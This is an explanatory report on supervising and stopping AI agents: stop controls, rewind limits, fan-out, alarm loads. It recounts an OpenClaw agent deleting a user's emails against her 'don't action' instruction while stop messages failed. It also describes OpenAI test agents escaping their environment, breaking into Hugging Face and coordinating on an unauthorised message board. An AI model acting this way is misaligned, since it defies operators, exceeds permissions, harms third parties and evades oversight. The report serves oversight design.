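*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 developers used a coding agent on the same series of tasks. Eight had a panel that showed the project as a graph, and the other eight used the same application with only the chat. The comparison isolates the effect of adding the graph panel, but it can't show how either version compares with a terminal, because both groups used a graphical application.

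*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents, rather than people, used graphical and command-line interfaces on 440 desktop tasks. The best agent using the screen completed 59 percent of the tasks, while the best one using commands completed 48 percent, or 69 percent after the researchers expanded its set of skills. A company might use these figures to decide how its agent should operate a spreadsheet, but they don't measure how well either interface helps an employee notice that the agent has changed the wrong cell.

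A useful experiment would give terminal users and panel users the same agent, the same information and the same stop control. Researchers would plant an error during a live run and measure how much damage the agent did before the person stopped it. To separate the effect of the interface from the effect of the display, some participants would need a terminal with a good summary and others a panel with only a raw log.

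### Does faster understanding lead to better intervention?

The argument for panels assumes that reading a trace faster helps people prevent damage. It does when damage builds up gradually. Suppose the folder agent deletes one file per second, and the office manager has to answer one question about the trace before she can tell that something is wrong. If she takes 90 seconds instead of 145, as AgentGUI's users did on average, she saves 55 files. But if the agent deletes "Budget (1)" first, she loses that file either way.

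The saving also depends on her asking the right question. In the final Magentic-UI study, participants worked faster but didn't catch any more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower checking is better. But it suggests that review time is a poor measure of a display's quality, since a person can finish quickly by overlooking the problem.

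Users who notice an error don't always correct it successfully either. The three participants who saw that the agent had estimated the aquarium's youth price still didn't reach the right answer. Other users have had trouble finding a way to make the correction. Magentic-UI's users wanted to go back to the step with the error, change it and continue from there. When the agent asked for approval, some wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal.

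People can also intervene well with little understanding. The supervisors in the split-screen study avoided harm by stopping the agent whenever it surprised them. This works if stopping causes little disruption, as it did for participants who could skip to the next task. The office manager could likewise pause the run when the number of files falls faster than she expected, then investigate. If she loses an hour of work each time, she will probably become less willing to stop on a suspicion.

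Understanding an agent's actions faster is therefore most likely to help when the operator already knows what to look for, the harm builds slowly, and the interface has a control that can correct the harm. However, no study described here measured whether faster readers prevented more damage during a live run.

The source of the information may matter more than its layout in a display that supports intervention. Mittal and colleagues argue that ordinary logs record events in order but leave users to connect them to the task they delegated. They recommend grouping actions by goal and showing evidence from the system, such as screenshots, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's report. The harness records every file the agent opened in the "Clients" subfolder, so it could show the office manager the single line "38 files deleted, 0 compared by content" beside the pause button.

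## Stopping an agent in time

An operator who notices a mistake can send a stop request or use an enforced stop. A stop request works only if the model reads it and complies, while an enforced stop is carried out by the harness, the operating system or an access system whatever the model does. The two can look the same on a phone, and an incident in February 2026 showed how much that can matter.

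### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. For weeks she used it on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She then asked it for the same kind of suggestions for her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

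The real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces older history with a summary when a long session approaches the limit, a step called compaction. Yue wrote, in posts reproduced by Willison (2026), that compaction had lost her original instruction. She wasn't sure this was the whole cause. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and told a commenter she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

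Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message to the agent, in which she wrote that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologized and saved a rule to its memory file about getting approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in that file survives compaction. However, the rule works only if the model follows it. If the harness had withheld the delete tool, compaction would have made no difference.

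Reports differ on how many emails she lost. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a researcher who said the agent deleted her "entire inbox". TechBriefly (2026) puts the number at more than 200. Windows Central and the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, say hundreds, and IBTimes UK says thousands.

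The best-supported figure is "hundreds" of emails, though nobody has published a count from the account itself. None of Yue's quoted posts supports "thousands". The "entire inbox" version doesn't fit the screenshot, in which one command excluded emails from after 15 February and those on a keep list. That command moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

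The story comes entirely from Yue's posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes it as something she reported, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it never happened. OpenClaw's code gives her account some independent support, because it explains why those particular messages would have failed.

### Why the messages failed

OpenClaw had an enforced stop that worked from a chat app. The harness checked each incoming message and halted the run if the entire message was "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit", "interrupt" or "/stop". This older list appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made soon after the incident. None of Yue's messages would have matched the list. That likely explains why they didn't stop the agent, but it is unconfirmed because the version she was running isn't public.

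A message that doesn't match a stop command goes to the model. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* says that the current default delivers it at the next boundary between steps. Other settings hold messages until the run ends. The OECD summary says the agent ignored Yue's commands, but the screenshot can't show that because the model may not have received them while it was deleting.

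The developers then added "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and a dozen other phrases. Their first version didn't treat "do not do that" as a stop, but the next test version does, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of Yue's commands would now halt the run. But "stop deleting my emails" isn't on the current list and would go to the model.

OpenClaw's web panel already had a Stop button that aborted the run, but it isn't known whether Yue could open the panel from her phone. If she could, the button would have been easier to use than the chat, because she wouldn't have had to guess which words would stop the agent.

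Yue needed an enforced stop that she could reach from her phone and recognise as a stop. The chat probably gave her one within reach, but she apparently didn't know the exact word to send. A panel is a good way to make the stop recognisable. The chat app could do this too, for example if the harness ended each progress message with a reminder to send "stop" as a message by itself.

OpenClaw also has an "interrupt" setting, which makes any new message abort the current run and start a new one. Even a question like the one Yue sent at 6:00 would then halt the run. The disadvantage is that an operator couldn't ask a harmless question without interrupting useful work.

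### Five levels at which a halt can act

Stopping the agent's main run doesn't necessarily stop everything it started. The agent may have launched child processes, which are programs that run separately, or sub-agents, which work on part of the task. It may also have queued messages or actions. The table gives the usual effects of a halt at each level, though products differ.

| Where the halt acts | Current action | Queued actions | Child processes and sub-agents | What the operator can undo |
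|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Usually finishes first | The model decides | Continue unless the model ends them | Whatever the agent or operator can still reverse |
| Harness interrupt | Ends, unless another system has already accepted it | The harness drops them or sends them on | Some end and some continue | File edits of which the harness kept a copy |
| Process kill | Ends on that computer | Wait in storage or disappear | May survive unless the operator ends them too | The same, if the saved copies are intact |
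| Withdrawal of credentials | The service may finish a request it has accepted | The service refuses them | Keep running, but lose access if they share the credentials | Whatever the service can restore |
| Shutdown of the machine or service | Ends wherever it had got to | Disappear, or resume after a restart | End on that machine only | Whatever the backups contain |

**A message to the model** is the gentlest option, but it normally waits for the current tool call to finish. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, pressing Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code's terminal sends the message sooner, but a running shell command then moves to the background and continues. If the office manager typed "stop deleting" and used this shortcut, the model would read her message while the deletion command was still running, and would then have to end the command itself.

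**A harness interrupt** doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts the agent's turn, and the harness then immediately sends any messages the operator had queued. Suppose the office manager had earlier queued "then clear out the old invoices". If she pressed Esc to save the budgets, the agent would start clearing out the invoices. She can prevent this by pressing the Up key to take the message back before she presses Esc.

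Background commands need a separate check. If an interrupt ends a sub-agent in the foreground, the background commands it started also end. Other background commands in a local terminal or desktop session have no time limit, but the operator can find and stop them in the "/tasks" list. In a cloud session, Claude Code stops each one when it reaches its time limit. This helps when the operator has walked away, because a cloud session keeps running after the app closes, but it is little help against a command that does damage within seconds.

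The same command can stop different things in different agents. In OpenClaw, "/stop" aborts the current run, clears the session's queue and stops the sub-agents that the run created. In Hermes, the open-source agent whose dashboard AgentGUI's testers used, "/stop" kills all running background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. Someone who switches between the two could easily stop background processes when they meant to stop the current run, or the reverse.

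OpenClaw's instructions for ending a background process are to ask the agent to run a kill command. The operator is then back to requesting a stop, from an agent that has already proved unreliable. If the loop deleting Yue's emails was running in the background, even the exact word "stop" might not have ended it.

Around the time of the incident, OpenClaw's *Slash commands* included "/kill" to abort one sub-agent or all of them, and "/steer" to redirect one. According to a later entry in OpenClaw's changelog, the harness now skips messages that were already queued when the operator sent "/stop". Without that cutoff, an instruction sent before the stop could restart the agent afterward.

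**Killing the process** stops an agent only if the operator picks the right process. In OpenParallax, a small agent project, closing the browser tab leaves the agent running, and pressing Ctrl+C in an attached terminal only disconnects the terminal. OpenParallax's *Slash Commands* tells users to run `openparallax stop`, which signals the agent's process and waits up to five seconds for it to shut down cleanly. On Linux and macOS, a program can delay or ignore this kind of signal, but not the stronger kill signal, which ends the program without giving it time to save its work.

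Claude Code stops its background tasks when the user exits. On macOS and Linux, this includes processes that have detached from the task's shell. If the user moves the session to the background instead of exiting, the tasks keep running with it. The session leaves the screen in both cases, so users can easily confuse the two.

**Withdrawing credentials** blocks the agent at the service it is using. For the shared folder, an administrator could revoke the agent's access in the storage service's settings. This stops the main agent, its sub-agents and any forgotten script at once, on any computer, provided they all use the same credentials. It also works when nobody can find the process. But some services accept an access token until it expires, even after someone revokes the permission behind it, so the agent may not stop immediately. And if the agent was logged in with the office manager's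 own account, she may lose access to the folder too.

**Shutting down the machine** stops everything running on it, but sometimes only temporarily. Willison notes that Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, skips a scheduled task if the computer is asleep and runs it automatically when the computer wakes. An operator who closes the laptop to prevent tonight's clean-up also has to cancel the schedule, or the clean-up may start when the laptop wakes in the morning.

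Operators can stop an agent that runs on a company platform by shutting down the service, and some enterprise consoles in the AI Agent Index offer no other way to stop one. Before buying such a platform, a company should find out whether withdrawing an agent also cancels runs already in progress.

### The time to intervene

How much harm a halt prevents depends on when it takes effect. The time from the start of the harm to the halt has five parts:

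```
time to intervene = notice + understand + decide + reach the control + halt
```

If the agent does harm at a steady rate, the loss is that rate multiplied by this total, up to the full amount at risk.

Suppose the folder agent has started deleting its list of 310 suspected duplicates, one file per second. The office manager is either at her desk with the terminal open or at lunch with her phone, from which she can trigger an enforced stop. All times in this example are invented.

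| Part | Terminal at hand | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Understand | 25 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Decide | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Reach the control | 3 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Halt | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 55 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Files deleted | 55 | 200 |

She loses 145 more files with the phone, 100 of them because she notices late. A stop button that took no time to reach and worked instantly would save only 30 files on the phone. An alert that reached her after 20 seconds instead of 120 would save 100, so with these numbers a designer should work on the alert first.

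The result changes if the phone can only send stop requests. Say she spends three minutes typing messages that have no effect, as Yue did, and then needs two minutes to get back to her desk. The total is now well over 310 seconds, so the agent finishes the list before she arrives.

Judging by her timestamps, Yue also spent most of her time trying to reach a control. She was asking questions at 6:00 and had decided to stop the agent by 6:01. At 6:03 she was still trying to stop it from her phone and hadn't yet headed for the computer. Better summaries or clearer traces could have saved her a minute at most.

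Slowing the agent down is as effective as speeding the person up, because the number of files lost is the agent's deletion rate multiplied by the time the person takes to stop it. If the harness allowed one deletion every ten seconds, the office manager on her phone would lose 20 files instead of 200, without reacting any faster. Deleting the full list would take 52 minutes, which hardly matters when nobody is waiting for the clean-up.

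This calculation counts every deleted file as a loss, although most of them really are duplicates. Suppose 12 of the 310 are files that somebody needs, scattered evenly through the list. She would then lose about two of them if she stopped the agent from the terminal (12 × 55 ÷ 310) and about eight if she stopped it from the phone. But errors this rare are harder to notice, so 20 seconds is probably too optimistic.

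The deletion rate may also change during a run, so someone watching the first minute can't assume that the next will do as little damage. If the agent starts four sub-agents that each delete as fast as it does, the rate rises to five files per second. The agents would then finish the whole list in 62 seconds, only seven seconds after she could have stopped them from the terminal.

### When a faster stop doesn't help

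The formula fails for a single irreversible action. If "Budget (1)" is the first file on the list and the storage service doesn't keep deleted files, the office manager loses it whether she takes 55 seconds or 200 to stop the agent.

She can prevent an action like the deletion only if she sees it coming early enough to intervene before it takes effect. If she gets no warning, she can't prevent it, however fast she reacts.

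A check before each deletion gives the operator time to stop it. If the harness showed each pending deletion and then waited two minutes, she could stop it from the terminal, which takes her 55 seconds, but not from the phone, which takes 200. A five-minute delay would be long enough for either. With a permission prompt, the harness waits until she answers, so she doesn't have to be fast, but she still has to pay attention. A deny rule would block deletions without requiring her to be fast or attentive.

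Similarly, a quick stop can prevent a second email to a client or a second payment, but not the first. An operator should therefore identify which of an agent's actions could do serious, permanent harm even if taken only once, and require a check before those run. For the rest, a stop control and a modest speed limit may be enough.

### What rewinding restores

A user who stops an agent too late can make up for it by undoing the agent's actions, but the undo functions in agent products cover less than their names suggest. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts and keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints. The user types "/rewind" or presses Esc twice with an empty input box, then chooses whether to restore the files, the conversation or both.

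According to Anthropic, rewinding reverses only changes that the agent made with its file-editing tools. It doesn't reverse shell commands, so a file deleted with "rm" stays deleted. It usually doesn't reverse edits made by sub-agents, the user or another session. Anthropic says rewinding doesn't replace version control, which keeps a permanent history of a project's files. The same limit on shell commands applies when developers run the agent from their own programs, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*.

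Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent's file changes in place, but the model no longer has the messages in which it made them. It may then work from an outdated list of files.

Hermes has a "/snapshot" command that restores the agent's own configuration and state. It could bring back Hermes's earlier settings, but if Hermes had tidied a folder, only the storage service could restore that folder.

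### Taking over

If the office manager takes over the client budgets and leaves the rest to the agent, the agent has to stop working on the budgets before she starts and learn what she changed before it resumes.

A terminal can support both steps, though not automatically. In Claude Code, a line that begins with an exclamation mark runs as a shell command without going through the model. The command and its output are added to the conversation, so the model has a record of what the user did. But if the agent is still working, the harness holds the command until the turn ends. If an office manager typed a command to move the budgets to safety without first pressing Esc to stop the agent, the agent could delete them before the command ran.

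The agent may also resume too early, because by default the model responds as soon as the output of the user's command appears. Users can switch this off, which is useful when they need to run several commands to fix a problem and don't want the model to respond after the first.

Herrmann argues that it should be clear to users whether an automated process has resumed after an intervention, and that interventions should be easy to start, finish and revise. By this standard, a panel with a "Take over" button should also show who currently controls the client budgets, and handing them back should be a separate, visible action.

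The agent's plan also needs updating when the agent gets control back. If the office manager has renamed some budget files and the agent resumes with its old list of duplicates, it may fail to find those files, or find different ones under the same names. It is safest to have the agent list the folder again before it deletes anything else.

### The cost of halting midway

Stopping an agent immediately can leave work in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. The folder agent also has 1,200 old files to archive. If the office manager stops it halfway through archiving a project, some of that project's documents will be in the archive and others in the main folder, and colleagues may think the missing ones are lost.

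A safe stopping point is a moment when the work is in a consistent state, which here would be after the agent has moved a complete project. An interface could offer two controls, one to halt now and one to halt after the current project. If 40 files remain in that project, the second takes 40 seconds longer at the agent's usual speed. That delay is reasonable when the agent is moving files correctly and the office manager only wants to pause for lunch. Halting now is better when the agent is deleting files that people need, because 40 more would be lost by waiting.

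The order of an agent's steps affects how much damage a halt can do. An agent that copies a file to the archive and then deletes the original can stop between the two steps and leave only an extra copy. If it deleted the original first and kept the contents only in memory, killing it before it wrote the archive copy would destroy the file.

A sudden halt can also leave the record incomplete. Suppose the agent has just emailed a client, and someone kills the process before the harness records the result. When the agent resumes, nothing in its history shows that the email went out, so it may send it again. A repeated payment can do harm, unlike a repeated deletion, so before restarting the agent, the operator should check the client's account or the outbox as well as the trace.

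Accidental stops are also a problem. OpenClaw's old list of stop phrases included "wait", which people often send when they only want to add a thought, but the current documentation no longer lists it. OpenClaw still halts only when a stop phrase is the whole message. If it reacted to "stop" anywhere in a message, "don't stop until the archive is finished" would end the run. However, this rule also makes OpenClaw miss some real requests to stop, such as Yue's.

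A confirmation prompt would prevent some accidents, but it would also delay the intervention. If the office manager took three seconds to read and answer it, she would lose three more files each time. A better design pauses the agent on the first press and asks for confirmation only before discarding the work. A mistaken pause then delays the work by a few seconds, so people have less reason to hesitate when they need to pause the agent.

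Yue had tested her agent for weeks, but only to see whether it made good suggestions, and she apparently never had a reason to stop it in the test inbox. An operator can rehearse a stop in a few minutes. The office manager could copy a few hundred unimportant files into a test folder, let the agent start deleting them, and halt it from her phone. She could then count the files that disappear after she presses the button to see how long the halt takes. If files keep disappearing, she has only sent a request to stop.

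## Supervising many agents at once

An operator with one agent only has to decide when to look at it, but an operator with several also has to decide which one to look at while the others keep working. Suppose the office manager's first clean-up went well, and she now runs eleven agents at once, each sorting a different client's records.

### Why one terminal per agent stops working

A person supervising 11 agents, each in its own terminal, can read only one or two terminals properly at a time. If she checked each one for 30 seconds in turn, a full round would take five and a half minutes. An agent that started deleting one file per second just after she moved on would delete 300 files before she came back.

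In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe the same problem for people who control several robots. They compare checking each robot in turn to a security system that shows a guard one camera at a time, so a fast intruder can slip past unseen. The system could instead show every robot and let the person choose, which leads to better choices but takes longer as the number of robots grows. Software could also choose the robot that most needs attention. This is quick, but only as good as the measure the software uses. In the security example, software that looks for movement would keep showing the guard trees blowing in the wind.

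A shared panel can combine the overview with the ranking. The office manager's might look like this (the clients are invented):

```
Larsen      deleting 240 files per 10 min (usually 20)
Brandt      lost access to the storage service
Okafor      waiting 6 min for an answer
8 others    working normally
```

Larsen's agent belongs at the top of the panel because it may be destroying files. Okafor's agent has waited longest, but it does nothing while it waits. A panel that ranked agents by lack of progress would put Larsen's last, because it is getting through its list faster than any other. Olsen and Goodrich similarly warn about a robot that approaches its target quickly while driving into a dead end.

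A supervisor can stop watching the panel as long as it sends an alert when something changes. The harness should trigger the important alerts, since the model may not recognise its own mistake. A terminal program could do all this too, because the benefit comes from having every agent in one list.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robot researchers estimate this number with a measure called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it back on track. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the estimate as:

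```
fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1
```

In this illustration, three interactions fit into one neglect time, so after helping one robot, the person can help three others before the first needs attention again, for a total of four.

If each of the office manager's agents can work for 20 minutes before it needs her help, and she takes two minutes to help it, her fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11. Eleven agents therefore seem just manageable.

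The two minutes have to cover more than typing an answer. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into choosing a robot, working out its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that as an instruction. They think working out the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. Each time the office manager switched agents, she would have to remember which client keeps two versions of a budget.

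Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed group, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the rest. One demanding agent can make the whole group fail this check. If Larsen's agent needs attention every five minutes and the other ten take two minutes each, she can't attend to all ten before the first needs her again.

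The estimate also depends on how much damage the operator will accept. If the office manager wants to catch a bad deletion within four minutes, the neglect time is four minutes and her fan-out is three, even if the agent could keep working for 20 minutes. Limiting how fast the agents delete would let her leave them alone for longer, but each would get less done.

### The time before anyone notices

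The original formula assumes that a person attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct this for uncrewed aircraft by adding waiting time:

```
fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1
```

An aircraft may wait because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In an experiment to measure both kinds of waiting, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft in two 30-minute sessions.

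| What the aircraft was waiting for | Average time |
|---|---|
| The operator to finish with another aircraft | 35 seconds |
| The operator to notice the problem | 264 seconds |
| The operator to solve the problem, once attending to it | 82 seconds |

Waiting caused by problems the operator had not noticed made up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version of the software. The 36 percent drop was for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. A 30-second veto offers little protection if the operator takes minutes to notice a problem.

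If the office manager's agents wait an average of one minute in her queue and another three minutes for her to notice a problem, her fan-out falls from eleven to four (20 ÷ 6 + 1 = 4.3).

These waits also make a faster display less useful. AgentGUI's users saved 55 seconds on each question. If she saved that much on each whole interaction, cutting it from 145 seconds to 90, she could supervise 14 agents instead of nine according to the original formula. With four minutes of waiting included, she could supervise four with either display.

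In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software showed the aircraft's schedules in a text table, and another showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The time operators took to solve problems didn't differ significantly between the two. But only three people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The text table was also part of a graphical program, not a terminal.

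Another version highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. In the harder session, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft needing help. An agent panel that constantly suggests small improvements could have the same effect.

### Queues and failures that happen together

The corrected formula still uses averages, but real requests come in clusters. The table uses a standard queueing model to show what would happen if the office manager's agents needed her at random times. The model keeps the same averages of 20 and two minutes and assumes she notices every request immediately.

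| Agents | Share of her time spent on them | Average wait before she starts | Requests per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 0.6 minutes | 1.8 |
| 7 | 59% | 1.7 minutes | 3.0 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes | 4.2 |

A supervisor with eleven agents is idle about a sixth of the time, yet the average request waits more than four minutes because several often arrive together. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that measure, seven agents would be a more sensible limit than eleven, even for someone who never misses a request.

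A four-minute wait does little harm if the agent has paused to ask a question, but it is much more serious if the agent is still running and making a mistake. Fan-out is therefore a better measure of how many agents a person can keep productive than of how many she can keep safe.

Simultaneous failures cause the most trouble, because agents are rarely as independent as the formula requires. The eleven agents share a model, a set of instructions and a storage service. If the instructions lead one agent to treat "Budget (1)" as a duplicate, the others will probably make the same mistake with their own clients' files. One agent's error can also spread to another's work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, warns that a small mistake can spread through workflows because agents act quickly and across many systems.

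### Stopping a group

Suppose all eleven agents start deleting the wrong files, each removing one every ten seconds. If the office manager needs 20 seconds to find and stop each agent, the last will run for 220 seconds, and together they will delete 132 files. With a group stop that takes 20 seconds, they will delete 22.

A group stop is most useful if the operator can choose which agents it covers, but some enterprise platforms in the AI Agent Index don't allow this. If the office manager could select agents by client, task or permission, she could stop every agent that can delete files and let those that only read files continue.

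The panel should also report which agents have halted. "9 of 11 halted" shows her that she still has two to deal with, whereas if a button only turns grey, she might think the problem is over. The stop has to cover sub-agents and prevent new agents in the same group from starting, or a scheduled job could restart the deletions a minute later. As with a single agent, she has less reason to hesitate if she can pause first.

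### What scripts and APIs do better

Scripts can go further by acting before a person has noticed anything. An administrator could connect one to the agents' API and have it run every few seconds:

```
for each agent in the group "client records":
    if it deleted more than 50 files in the last 10 minutes:
        pause the agent
        check that it has halted
        alert the office manager
```

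The script runs the same checks on every agent, whether there are eleven or two hundred, at any hour. It cuts the time to notice a failure from minutes to seconds, but only for failures its author anticipated. It can also retry the halt command on any agent that doesn't stop and keep an exact record of its own actions.

A limit on volume would miss a single wrong deletion. A person has to handle the failures that nobody anticipated, and needs the panel's overview to do so.

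A script can pause the wrong agents, so before any bulk change that isn't urgent, it should list the agents it will affect and wait for confirmation. In an emergency, waiting for confirmation may take too long, so it helps to define and test groups of agents in advance.

### How many alerts a person can handle

Chemical plants and power stations have dealt with overloaded operators for decades. EEMUA 191 and the ISA-18.2 standard guide the design of their alarms. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, dates the first edition of EEMUA 191 to 1999 and ISA-18.2 to 2009. EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, published the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, titled *Alarm Systems*, in November 2024.

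According to ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) shows how far industry was from that:

| | EEMUA's recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
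| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

*Alarm management by numbers*, from Emerson, another control-system supplier, gives a slightly looser target of one or two alarms per ten minutes and recommends action above three. By that standard, four of the office manager's agents, together making 1.8 requests per ten minutes, would be acceptable. Seven would be right at the limit, and eleven would exceed it.

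Permission prompts could increase the load much further. If each of the eleven agents asked for approval once a minute, she would get 110 prompts in ten minutes. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on both guides, describes an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage effectively, and gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. The flood continues until the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

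These limits come from plant control rooms, and nobody has shown that they suit people who supervise agents. An unanswered permission prompt is usually less dangerous than an unanswered alarm, because the agent waits for a reply, whereas a plant process, such as a tank filling, continues. But judging an agent's request can mean reading several files, while a plant operator may recognise a familiar alarm in seconds.

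The industry's definition of an alarm is easier to apply to agents. IChemE describes an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act. "Agent finished" doesn't meet this definition, so it belongs in the list, not on the office manager's phone. ABB and Emerson also give high priority to only about 5 percent of alarms. If a panel marks every deletion as urgent, she can't tell which one to look at first.

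One shared failure can flood the operator with alerts. If the storage service stops working and eleven agents each report it, the operator gets eleven alerts about one problem. The panel should combine them into a single line, such as "11 agents lost access to storage". EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* warns that the volume of alarms can cause failures, because designers keep adding alarms for new risks until the operator can't cope.

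### Skilled monitoring or less checking?

Running many agents is practical only if each one needs few approvals, and people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the February usage study mentioned earlier, reports that full automatic approval in Claude Code rises from about 20 percent of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also become more common. People with around ten sessions interrupt 5 percent of turns, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and more experienced users interrupt about 9 percent.

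Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. But interruptions would probably rise even if people monitored no better than before, because people who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and need to interrupt the agent only after they turn off the prompts.

The growth in fully automatic sessions could explain the increase in interruptions without any increase in skill. Suppose people interrupt only in these sessions, and at the same rate regardless of experience. If the share of fully automatic sessions doubles from 20 to 40 percent, interruptions also double, from 5 to 10 percent of turns, which is close to the 9 percent Anthropic observed. The assumption is too simple, since people also interrupt when they approve actions manually.

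Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In 32 percent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests they were following the work. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user could notice a stuck agent without reading its output. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and the published breakdown doesn't separate new users from experienced ones.

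The experienced users are also an unusual group and may have worked differently from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

A higher interruption rate is not always a good sign. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes, or because they miss more of its mistakes. Researchers would need an experiment with planted errors to distinguish these explanations.

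Experienced users still pay some attention, but an average of 9 percent could combine people who watch closely with others who never look. The average also doesn't show how many sessions each person was running at once, and someone who monitors one agent well may not be able to monitor eleven.

Agents can reduce the need for monitoring by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason it stops is to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent). Each question gives the office manager a useful check but also adds a request to the queue.

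The 20 and 40 percent figures come from a period when manual approval was the default. Many Claude Code users now start with classifier review, so a user who lets the agent run without prompts may never have changed the settings. The change may also shift some review work to colleagues, who typically review pull requests (proposed code changes). According to Anthropic, Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests.

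### The Hugging Face timeline

An incident in July 2026 shows how long a problem among many agents can go unrecognised, even at a company that builds them. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models when agents in the tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

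| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to take an affected internal system offline. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network. |
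| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion ended. Almost all of the time to intervene was spent noticing and understanding the problem. Even a stop button that worked instantly on 20 July would have been a week too late to protect Hugging Face.

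More alerts might not have been enough. Staff investigated both of the alerts they received before the intrusion, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see why it mattered that the agents were communicating with each other. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation of the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, only some of which attacked Hugging Face.

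If each person could supervise four agents, 1,200 agents running at once would require 300 supervisors. At this scale, software has to do most of the monitoring and send only a few alerts to people with the knowledge and authority to stop a run. OpenAI's plans include better monitoring and more centralised incident response. It also says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but it had switched some safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

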